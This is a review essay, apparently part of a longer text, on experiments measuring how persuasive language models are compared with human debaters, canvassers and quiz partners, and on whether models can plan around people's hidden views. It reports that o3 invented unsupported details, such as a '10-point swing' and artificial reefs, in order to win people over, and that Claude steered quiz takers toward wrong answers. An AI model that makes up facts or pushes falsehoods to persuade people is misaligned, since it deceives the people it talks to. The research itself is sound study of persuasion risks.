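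Responsive selection may still be useful. The generic model still received people's messages and may not have followed its instructions perfectly, although the coding did find less personalization, empathetic listening and rapport-building. Elections may also suit generic arguments unusually well, because many voters care about the same few issues. For conspiracy beliefs, a conversation worked much better than a generic fact sheet.

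The turnout results are not convincing evidence that tailoring mattered. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the normal pro-Trzaskowski model raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to the pro-Nawrocki one. This effect disappeared with the untailored generic model, but it also disappeared when the model kept the participant's views and lost only its instructions on style.

An experiment could separate the number of facts from their relevance by varying both. Participants would get either three or twelve facts, answering either their own concerns or someone else's, in messages of the same length. If the effect comes from the amount of information, twelve facts should persuade more than three, and it should matter little whose concerns they answer. If it comes from choosing facts that answer the participant's concerns, three relevant facts should persuade about as well as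 twelve chosen for someone else.

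## Why do models out-persuade skilled human persuaders in text?

Most early experiments compared models with survey-takers, who should be easier to beat than people who argue for a living. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better than people in some of these comparisons and worse in others, and that study context explained much of the variation. Weak opposition may account for some of the models' wins. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, the human debaters were ordinary survey participants, and many had to defend a view they did not hold.

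Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 295 human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers, to test models against stronger opponents. The first version of their paper was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

### Laypeople, tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

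In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or abolishing the two-child limit on benefits. The opinion ratings and the non-political control conversations followed the 2025 design. Software matched each participant with either a model or a human persuader who was online, and nobody told participants which they had. The six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

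| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None; £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 earlier conversations each; £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; £30 an hour, same prizes | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
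| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour, same prizes | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which positions would be easiest to argue, and the other human persuaders had to argue the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

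The paper gives AI's lead over the debaters as both 4.6 pp and 6.0 pp. The 4.6 pp figure uses AI's average effect across all three experiments on attitudes (about 12.9 pp), while the 6.0 pp figure uses its effect in the first experiment alone (about 14.3 pp). The 6.0 pp figure is the closer comparison because the debaters competed in that first experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the averages hid a few brilliant human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual persuader was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for AI. Persuaders in the same group also differed little, with a typical spread of only about 0.7 pp. Individual talent seems to matter little in a short typed conversation, at least among people with similar preparation.

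AI's lead was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. It was 7.0 pp for someone a quarter of the way up the range of prior knowledge and 5.4 pp for someone three quarters of the way up. This is consistent with part of the lead coming from telling people things they did not know. The lead varied more with people's starting opinions, from 8.7 pp among those who began with low agreement to 3.7 pp among those with high agreement, but people who already agree have less room to move.

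### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

In the second experiment, the team tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI. They built the debaters a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, 43 returning debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there.

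After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI still beat them by 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7).

The team removed the models' advantage in speed and length. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each message and aim for the debaters' average length.

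Models are bad at hitting an exact word count, so the team adjusted the instruction every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected, the next day's target was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. The new target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51. In practice, the messages averaged about 55 words.

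At that length and speed, AI no longer had any lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5) compared with the same models writing freely.

This is the best evidence so far that models beat expert humans because they can write more. The models and the persuasion strategy were the same with and without the limits, and participants were randomly assigned, so the limits on length and speed must have caused the drop. The drop would be hard to explain if the models' lead came mainly from understanding the other person better, since that skill should still give them an edge in a 55-word message.

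The limits removed AI's lead but left most of its effect. Constrained AI still moved people by about 9.7 percentage points, or 70% of its effect without limits, with messages less than a fifth as long. Even without an advantage in quantity, the model did as well as elite debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid research and been coached against it.

That 30% loss is also smaller than the simplest version of fixed delivery predicts. Claims per conversation fell by about two thirds, from 37 to 12, so if every claim were equally persuasive and nothing else mattered, the effect should have fallen by two thirds too. Perhaps the later claims in a long message add little, or perhaps a model with less space picks the arguments that best answer what the participant has said, which would be responsive selection. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

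The experiment also cannot separate the effect of message length from that of speed, because the team limited both together. Length probably mattered more, since the software capped conversations at ten turns rather than by time, and a slow persuader could still write long messages if the participant was willing to wait.

The software also caused some of the humans' slowness. It disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not start typing until the participant had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the persuaders compared with settings where they could paste in prepared answers. A campaign worker with a good file of such answers might close part of the gap without AI.

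Speech would also change the comparison, because the debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, far slower than people normally talk. Face-to-face persuaders can build rapport, and a friend or colleague starts with trust that a stranger in a chat window lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to any of these situations.

### Does the number of claims explain the tie?

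Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims in a conversation. They had already found in 2025 experiments that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. If they are right, limiting AI should mainly make it seem less informative, and the number of claims should predict how persuasive both humans and models are.

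Participants' ratings fit the first prediction fairly well. When the AI was constrained, people gave ratings about 11.8 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment of the conversation by 6.4, while the AI's apparent humanness rose by 7.5. Because feeling understood also dropped substantially, the limits may have reduced the AI's responsiveness as well as the information it gave.

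The second prediction also did well. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. To see whether it could account for AI's lead, the team fitted a model that amounts to

after = a + b × before + c × log(claims) + d × human

where "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI. The number d is the remaining difference between a human and an AI who make equally many claims. Leaving out constrained AI, d was −0.9 pp (−3.0 to 1.1), a small and uncertain advantage for AI. Including constrained AI, it was +1.4 pp (−0.1 to 3.0), which slightly favors humans.

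In this analysis, AI has no clear lead after adjusting for the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with the number of claims explaining much of the lead. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, so the amount of explanation may account for part of the pattern, as it may in the 2025 data.

The tie between constrained AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain this way. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that the debaters went from about 3.0 claims to 4.6. Constrained AI made about 12, or 2.6 times as many, and was no more persuasive. Its longer conversations, which averaged 6.4 turns against 4.7 for the debaters, explain part of the gap in claims. But it also made nearly twice as many claims per turn, about 1.9 against 1.0.

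Both groups had an effect of about 9.7 pp, which works out to 2.1 pp per claim for the debaters and 0.8 pp for constrained AI. These figures are calculated only from published averages, and they exaggerate the difference if the first few claims in a conversation have most of the effect. A fairer check assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of the number of claims adding the same amount to the effect.

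The number of claims rises from 3.0 for uncoached debaters to 37 for unconstrained AI, which is about 3.6 doublings. The effect rises from 8.3 pp to 13.9 pp, or roughly 1.5 pp per doubling. The table applies this rate to the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Ratio of claims | Predicted difference | Observed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | 1.5 | 1.0 pp | 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5) |
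| Constrained AI, compared with coached debaters | 2.6 | 2.1 pp | 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Unconstrained AI, compared with constrained AI | 3.1 | 2.5 pp | 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5) |

The rate fits the coaching result, though that result's interval is wide enough to fit many other rates. But constrained AI did worse than its claim count predicts, whether compared with the debaters or with the same models writing freely. In both comparisons, the prediction falls just outside the interval. The calculation is rough because it relies on a line through two rounded averages, and the claim counts for debaters come from only 40 people. Still, it agrees with the regression, where adding constrained AI shifted the result in favor of humans.

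So humans may well persuade more with each claim than a model under the same limits. One possible reason is that they choose their claims better, since a debater who can make only one point per message has to work out which point will matter to the other person. If so, the AI made up for choosing less well by making more claims.

The AI may also have left too little room to explain its claims. Under the length limits, it made about one claim per 29 words, compared with one per 50 to 55 when it wrote freely (assuming conversations of typical length) and one per 60 for the coached debaters. The limits made the AI's messages much denser, and a list of bare facts may persuade people less than a fact whose significance is explained. The automated count could also have missed facts that humans expressed loosely, which would make their claims look more persuasive than they were.

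To help explain the debaters' apparent advantage, researchers could limit a model to 55 words and randomly tell it either to make two claims per message or to make one and explain it. If one explained claim worked better, the advantage would come more from explanation than from skill at reading people. If it didn't, how the debaters choose their claims would become a more likely reason.

### Confident language

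*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence pointing to a different feature of what models write, how sure they sound. In the experiment, quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. They earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, software randomly decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer.

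Of the 1,242 participants, 354 took the quiz with a human persuader, 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 alone. The rest were the human persuaders. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful.

| | Claude | Paid humans | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed the persuader, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |
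| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answers and to 62.4% when humans did. Claude had more room to show an advantage when arguing for wrong answers, because most people already leaned toward the right ones.

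Liu and colleagues counted maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead over humans came from using them. Claude scored 0.15 higher than humans on the study's scale of maximizer density, and each unit on that scale was associated with 10.4 percentage points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead that may have come from maximizers. Hedging words such as "maybe" showed no such link.

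When the analysis included several features at once, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant share of Claude's lead, about 1.4 pp (0.7 to 2.7) of the total 7.9 pp. Liu and colleagues conclude that conviction may be part of the reason for Claude's success and that length alone is not enough to explain it. But the estimate for length was much larger, at 4.8 pp, and was not significant only because it was so imprecise (−1.4 to 10.9).

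That imprecision is not surprising, because Claude averaged 70 words per question and humans averaged 14. There can't have been many cases where a human wrote at length or Claude wrote briefly, and estimating the effect of length separately depends on such cases. The results are compatible with length explaining most of Claude's lead or none of it, so they do not contradict the throughput explanation.

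A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 weakens the confidence explanation. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, but its overall compliance rate was not significantly higher than that of the human persuaders from the first study (62.6% against 59.3% on the questions the two studies shared). DeepSeek did beat them when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that its confident style helped but that other features of its writing worked against it. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

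Confidence may also matter more in a quiz than in a conversation about policy. Someone who cannot remember a piece of trivia has to guess whether their partner knows it, and a confident tone is one of the few clues. A policy question, such as whether Britain should raise the pension age, doesn't have an answer that a partner can simply know. An experiment that gave people the same claims with and without words such as "definitely" would show how much a confident tone adds to persuasion in each setting.

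An advantage of this kind can also wear off. In the quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of humans on the first question and lost about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its advice less often (60.5% against 72.6%). The same experience with a human partner made no difference. People seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, which they have little chance to do in a single conversation about one policy.

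### When an audience hears both sides

In all of these experiments, only the person the model was trying to persuade could argue against it. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instead held 100 six-turn, Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters, rather than the opponent, judged each anonymized debate.

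Llama won 51.2% of the judgments, close to the 50% expected by chance, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

This result is much weaker than the models' results against elite debaters in private conversations. The model's age may be part of the reason, since Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 and most of the models in the 2026 experiments are newer. The setting may matter too, because a skilled opponent can rebut the weakest of a model's many claims in front of the audience, while a participant alone with the model usually lacks the knowledge to do so. Raters were also judging who argued better, which is different from changing their own minds, although Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters'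 opinions tended to move toward the side they thought had won, whether human or AI.

If rebuttal limits a model's persuasiveness, then part of its advantage in private conversation comes from having no opponent to rebut it. Running the same model in private conversations and in debates with an opponent, with the same topics and length limits, would test this.

### Do the same methods get people to act?

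The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. The team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm whose fundraisers had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model that discussed a non-political topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

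AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 14.7 pp more than the canvassers did, or nearly 15 pence per participant. In the first version of the paper, the lead was smaller, at 10.8 pp (6.4 to 15.1), with AI raising donations by 17.2 pp over the control group and the canvassers raising them by 6.4 pp. In that version, people who talked with AI were 6.0 pp more likely to give anything, and those who gave also gave more.

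The AI beat professional fundraisers on behalf of their own former client, but this does not show that volume was the reason. The experiment lacked the slowed-down AI that made the policy result informative. The AI was also instructed differently, to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves instead of facts about the issue in general.

Participants' ratings suggest that the AI did more than inform them. They rated it above the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the team measured. The largest differences were in helping people form a concrete plan to act (15.0 points), getting them to commit step by step (12.6) and showing them what a donation achieves (10.3). The AI's instructions mentioned only the last of these. However, people who enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it more highly, so these scores are weak evidence of what caused the donations.

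*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives a more direct reason to doubt that the explanation for opinions carries over to actions. In it, the issue-information prompt did well on attitudes but not on behavior. The team had chosen its donation prompt because of that study, which ran two experiments with 14,779 people on real petitions about topics such as asylum seekers' right to work and facial recognition. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

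In the second of these experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 pp on average. The prompt that asked for facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 pp, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 pp, and leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6 pp. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them raised it the most, by 23.7 pp.

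In the 2025 experiments, a similar menu of strategies changed opinions less than asking the model for facts did. The menu's success with petitions could mean that models can choose a suitable approach when the goal is action. But participants' ratings suggest that the model used nearly all the strategies at once, so using more techniques may have helped more than picking the right one. The menu beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 percentage points.

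The information prompt still had a large effect on signing. But results for opinions may not predict which strategy will work best for actions. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on support for a petition and effects on signing it was only 0.18. Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, it was 0.05. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, though eight or 15 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

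Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mostly from those who already did. People who already want more trees protected do not need more facts about trees, and may only need a reason to fill in the form now.

### How long does the effect last?

Most of the political effect fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

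The 2026 experiments had a much longer gap before the follow-up. In September 2026, the team invited all the participants to answer the same questions again. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, leaving it at about 15% of its original size. The team had not preregistered this follow-up. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

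These figures suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank each month to 42% of its size the month before, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted far better, with no significant rebound after two months in the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. One reason could be that corrected factual errors often stay corrected, while people keep hearing new arguments on both sides of a political question. People may also forget the facts that moved them. No experiment has tested whether people who remember more of a conversation also keep more of the change.

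The effects of human persuaders also faded substantially. If they shrank in the same proportion as the AI's effects, a lead of 4.6 to 6.0 pp over elite debaters would fall to less than 1 pp after ten months. In that case, a campaign would get nearly all of the advantage if it talked to voters the day before an election, but very little if it talked to them the previous winter.

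## Can models find out what a person thinks and plan around it?

In most of the experiments so far, people told the model what they thought without much encouragement. A believer in a conspiracy theory typed out her evidence, and a voter explained his concerns. A model can respond to such remarks even if it is bad at eliciting them. To plan a conversation, though, it has to find out what it needs to know, and the evidence that models can do this has been discouraging. Models did worse when told to listen before arguing, and profiles of participants added little in the largest experiments. But a model could do well in those experiments without finding out anything, so they are weak tests of this ability.

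Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people know and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box while she is away. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket understands that her belief differs from the facts. Language models often pass written versions of this test, but small changes to the story can make them fail.

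Moore and colleagues object that a model can pass the test by applying a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. The model is also outside the story and has nobody to talk to. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a significant gap between models' scores on story tests and their performance in live interaction. Moore and colleagues wanted to measure planning theory of mind, their term for using an understanding of someone's beliefs and wishes to choose actions that will change what the person does.

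### A game in which telling everything loses

In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not change three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. Only the persuader knows all nine of these facts.

The target scores each proposal by adding a point for every known effect it likes and subtracting one for every known effect it dislikes. Unknown effects count as zero. In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes safety, speed and trust, but doesn't know four facts: A speeds up development, C reduces safety, and B both speeds up development and raises trust. The table uses starting scores that fit this example.

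| What the persuader has revealed so far | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If the persuader only praises A, the result is a tie, and the target keeps the proposal it first preferred. To win, the persuader also has to criticize C and say nothing about B. Telling the target everything makes B the best choice, and the persuader loses.

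Which facts will persuade a target depends on its values. If another target dislikes rapid development, telling it that A speeds up development makes A less attractive. The values and missing facts vary from game to game, so no single speech works reliably.

A persuader that reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never revealing either of the two facts that ruin the game. The part in brackets is the chance that both winning facts come up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6. For the first experiment, Moore and colleagues used a more generous chance baseline of 10%.

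### o3 against a program

The target in the first experiment was a computer program that accepted every fact it was given and revealed nothing about itself unless asked. The persuader could send eight messages of up to 300 characters. In one version of the game, the persuader was shown the target's knowledge and values, but in the other it had to ask about them.

The model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained this reasoning with reinforcement learning, but nothing public suggests that the training rewarded persuasion, so o3's results here count as zero-shot. It played about 200 games in each version, and 124 people from Prolific together played about as many.

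When the persuader could see the target's views, o3 won 65% of games and humans won 22%. When the views were hidden, o3 won 6% and humans won 29%.

In the hidden version, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts. Humans asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed five facts at random, which would win about 7% of games.

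o3 did ask questions, but sometimes too late. In one game that Moore and colleagues published, its opening message promoted proposal A because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. Only in its fourth message did it check whether the target wanted either of these, and the target disliked both. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" and its other effects were small, although the game has no such sizes. The program ignored this.

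These results are close to what responsive selection predicts. o3 could choose suitable facts when it was given the target's views, but failed when it had to find out those views from a target that volunteered nothing.

The human average of 29% is low, but results varied widely. Some people never won, while others won every game they played. Seeing the target's views did not help humans, much as the profiles did not help the human debaters in the study by Salvi and colleagues. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and many participants may have struggled with the instructions.

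### Was the problem mind-reading or a failure to ask?

Moore and colleagues suggest that humans reason about how beliefs and wishes cause behavior, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. But they accept that o3 could also have failed because of limits on planning or memory, an unusually uncooperative target, or mistakes by the software that interpreted the messages.

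Mistakes by the software are unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-4o sorted messages into questions and revealed facts. A human checked 74 of its decisions about questions and 74 about facts, and agreed with 95% and 89% of them, respectively. The same software handled the version in which o3 won 65% of games. Memory is also a poor explanation, because o3 could reread the whole conversation and had to handle much the same facts in both versions.

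Experiments with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, help separate understanding the target from deciding to ask about their views. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game and tested the model on it. The model won 78% of games when it could see the target's views and about 20% when it couldn't. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for humans.

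The team then changed the hidden version in several ways and ran 20 games of each. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences did not raise o1-preview's success rate. Showing the model one well-played game with a different target raised the rate to 60%. Requiring it to choose explicitly, in a fixed format, between asking and revealing raised the rate to 80%. With only 20 games each, the 95% intervals are roughly 39% to 78% and 58% to 92%, but both lie well above 20%.

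o1-preview could use the target's answers once the set-up led it to collect them. Its failure in the ordinary game therefore looks more like a poor choice of first step than an inability to reason about another mind. But GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in these variants without winning more often, so they seem to have been unable to carry out the later steps too. The team did not run the variants with o3, and o3's failure could have a different cause.

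Being told to persuade may itself discourage models from asking questions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared models' replies in simulated conversations with and without an instruction to persuade. With the instruction, models relied even more on information and dropped techniques that encourage people to reflect. If o3 behaves similarly, its weakness may come partly from just presenting a case, which works badly when it doesn't know what the listener wants.

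### The same game with people as targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as the targets. Moore and colleagues assigned them values and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the team estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | Target's views | o3 | Human persuaders |
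|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

o3 now won more often than human persuaders in every version. However, the differences were statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's views. With hidden views, the evidence is that o3 did at least about as well as ordinary people, which is still a large change from its 6% against the program.

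o3's 94% comes from winning 17 of only 18 games, and its 43% comes from 23 games. The samples were small because Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice, before any messages, did not fit the target's values. These exclusions removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third.

When the team put those games back in, o3's lead with hidden views in the third experiment became significant, but the gap between o3's results with shown and hidden views was no longer significant. The experiment is too small to show whether that gap is real. If o3 can persuade nearly everyone whose views it can see but fewer than half of those whose views it can't, a model that was better at asking people for their views could be much more persuasive.

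### Why did people give in when the program would not?

People made o3's task easier by volunteering what they thought. When people's views were hidden from it, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. In one game about school lunches, the target said they preferred proposal A because it improved animal welfare and kept plenty of choice. o3 had not planned to find this out, but it replied that a long menu led to wasted food and unhealthy meals, and the target switched to B.

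What people volunteered can't be the whole explanation, though. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the second experiment, when targets' views were hidden, o3 would have persuaded the program in 2% of games, although it persuaded people in 51%. If o3 had used what people told it to pick the right facts, those facts should have persuaded the program too.

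Some of the difference comes from how the program handles ties. Across the second experiment, people and the program made different choices in 39% of games. In about half of those, the two choices were equally good for the target given the facts revealed. The program always kept its first preference in a tie, while a person could agree to the persuader's proposal without accepting a worse option. In the other half, the person's choice was better for the target given all the facts. The human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have.

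This weakens the idea that o3 won by talking people into bad decisions. In many games, the persuader and target could both do well, and people found such outcomes more readily than the program did. In the third experiment, a persuader could also change what a target cared about, which was impossible with the program. But the team estimated the targets' values from a few survey answers, so some apparent changes in values may be errors in those estimates.

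Moore and colleagues also suspect that o3 benefited from giving more information. When views were hidden, it revealed 4.4 facts per game in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third, about twice as many as human persuaders did. It wrote about 41 words per message, compared with 17 for humans.

The paper's statistics do not support this explanation. In an analysis that included both o3 and human persuaders, persuaders were not significantly more successful in games with more revealed facts. Longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment and had no significant link to success in the third. o3's messages were nearly always longer than the humans', so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of length from the effect of who was writing, but it gives no sign that saying more helped.

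The analysis also leaves out much of the information that o3 provided, because it counts only the nine facts in the game, such as whether a proposal raises energy production. In a conversation about ocean energy, when a target asked how one proposal would strengthen marine ecosystems, o3 described floating devices that act as artificial reefs and a promise to spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral. None of this was in the game, which specifies only the direction of each effect, so o3 must have made it up. The program would have ignored these details, but they may have helped persuade people. Counting all the checkable claims, as in the British experiments, would test the volume explanation better.

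The ocean-energy conversation also shows how much o3 could adapt without planning, since each detail it invented answered a question the target had just asked. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind. Their results support this, but they don't show that o3 gives everyone the same speech. The experiments leave plenty of room for responsive selection, and the program was designed to stay silent so that o3 would lack the material for it.

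Human persuaders also changed their approach with human targets. When the target's views were hidden, they asked an average of 6.1 questions per game with the program but only 1.6 and 1.3 with people, and their messages in the second experiment would have convinced the program only 2% of the time. They had shown some ability to plan when the game required it, but mostly didn't plan when talking to another person.

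In these experiments, o3 was weak at finding out what a person thinks and planning around it, but neither o3 nor human persuaders needed to do much of this to persuade people in a brief text chat. It may matter more with someone who has reason to hide their views, such as a buyer negotiating a price. The targets had no such reason and little personal stake in policies for mining the Moon or generating power from the sea.

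### Evidence from newer models

o3 is an old model by the standards of 2026, and its results may not hold for newer ones. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found that GPT-5 was better than people at a different kind of planning. Models had to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving them and various objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could bring both there, send Liam out and then move Ava.

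GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks that involved false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.1, released at about the same time, succeeded in 36%, and human participants scored between the two. The humans were not a random sample, because they had passed two easy screening tasks. Their results varied less from one setting to another than GPT-5's did.

This is good evidence that at least one newer model can work out which events will produce a given belief. But the characters went wherever the model sent them and had no hidden preferences to discover, so the task resembles the version of MindGames in which o3 could already see the target's views and did well. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 would ask the right questions when it can't see the target's views.

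In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models infer what people in written persuasive dialogues wanted and believed, without asking them. A small model with an added procedure for reasoning about such dialogues predicted beliefs 22.8% better than GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-5 had room to improve even when the dialogue already contained the evidence, at least as human annotators judged it.

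Models sometimes adapt their arguments to clues about a person. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), one persuader changed its argument to suit a scientific way of thinking after a client described themselves as a "lab tech". A less successful one recommended journaling to someone who wanted quick results. These are selected examples, so they show that models can adapt in this way, but not how often they do or how much it adds. In the successful example, the client also supplied the clue in conversation, as people did for o3.

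A model can also get information about a person without asking for it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly received people's physiological signals while it tried to persuade them. When it had the signals, it asked fewer questions, and participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Ratings of persuasiveness do not reliably indicate changes of opinion, and the reason for the difference was not clear from the conversation logs. Still, the result fits MindGames, where models did better with information they already had than with information they had to seek.

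The closest test of whether newer models can discover hidden views uses simulated people. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), persuaders talked to a language model that played someone with a concealed reason for resisting. The person might hold a firm factual belief, feel that the proposal threatened their identity, resent pressure or have mixed feelings. Each reason called for a different approach, and if the persuader repeated an approach more than twice without progress, the simulated person became permanently resistant to it.

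The team tested five prompted models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 120 scenarios. The best won full agreement in only 25.8% of conversations. Outright refusals were uncommon, at 4% to 11% for every persuader in the study. The weaker persuaders differed from the stronger ones mainly in how many of their conversations ended without a decision.

A persuader could fail here because it misjudged why the person resisted or because it judged correctly and argued badly, so the low score alone does not show that the models were poor at discovering hidden views. The researchers also wrote the rules for changing the simulated person's mind, and real people may be easier to persuade, as they were for o3. A direct test would run the hidden version of MindGames with current models and human targets who have an incentive not to reveal their preferences. Comparing those games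 with ones in which the persuader can see the preferences would show how much asking better questions could help.

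## How much does training for persuasion add?

Most of the models described so far were only prompted to persuade. A developer could also train a model on outcomes, scoring each conversation by how far the participant's opinion moved. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence of what this adds, because they compared trained and untrained versions of the same models in live conversations with thousands of people. One of their methods trained the model to imitate successful conversations, and the other chose the best of several drafts without changing the model that wrote them. Neither method went as far as reinforcement learning.

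### Bigger models and newer post-training

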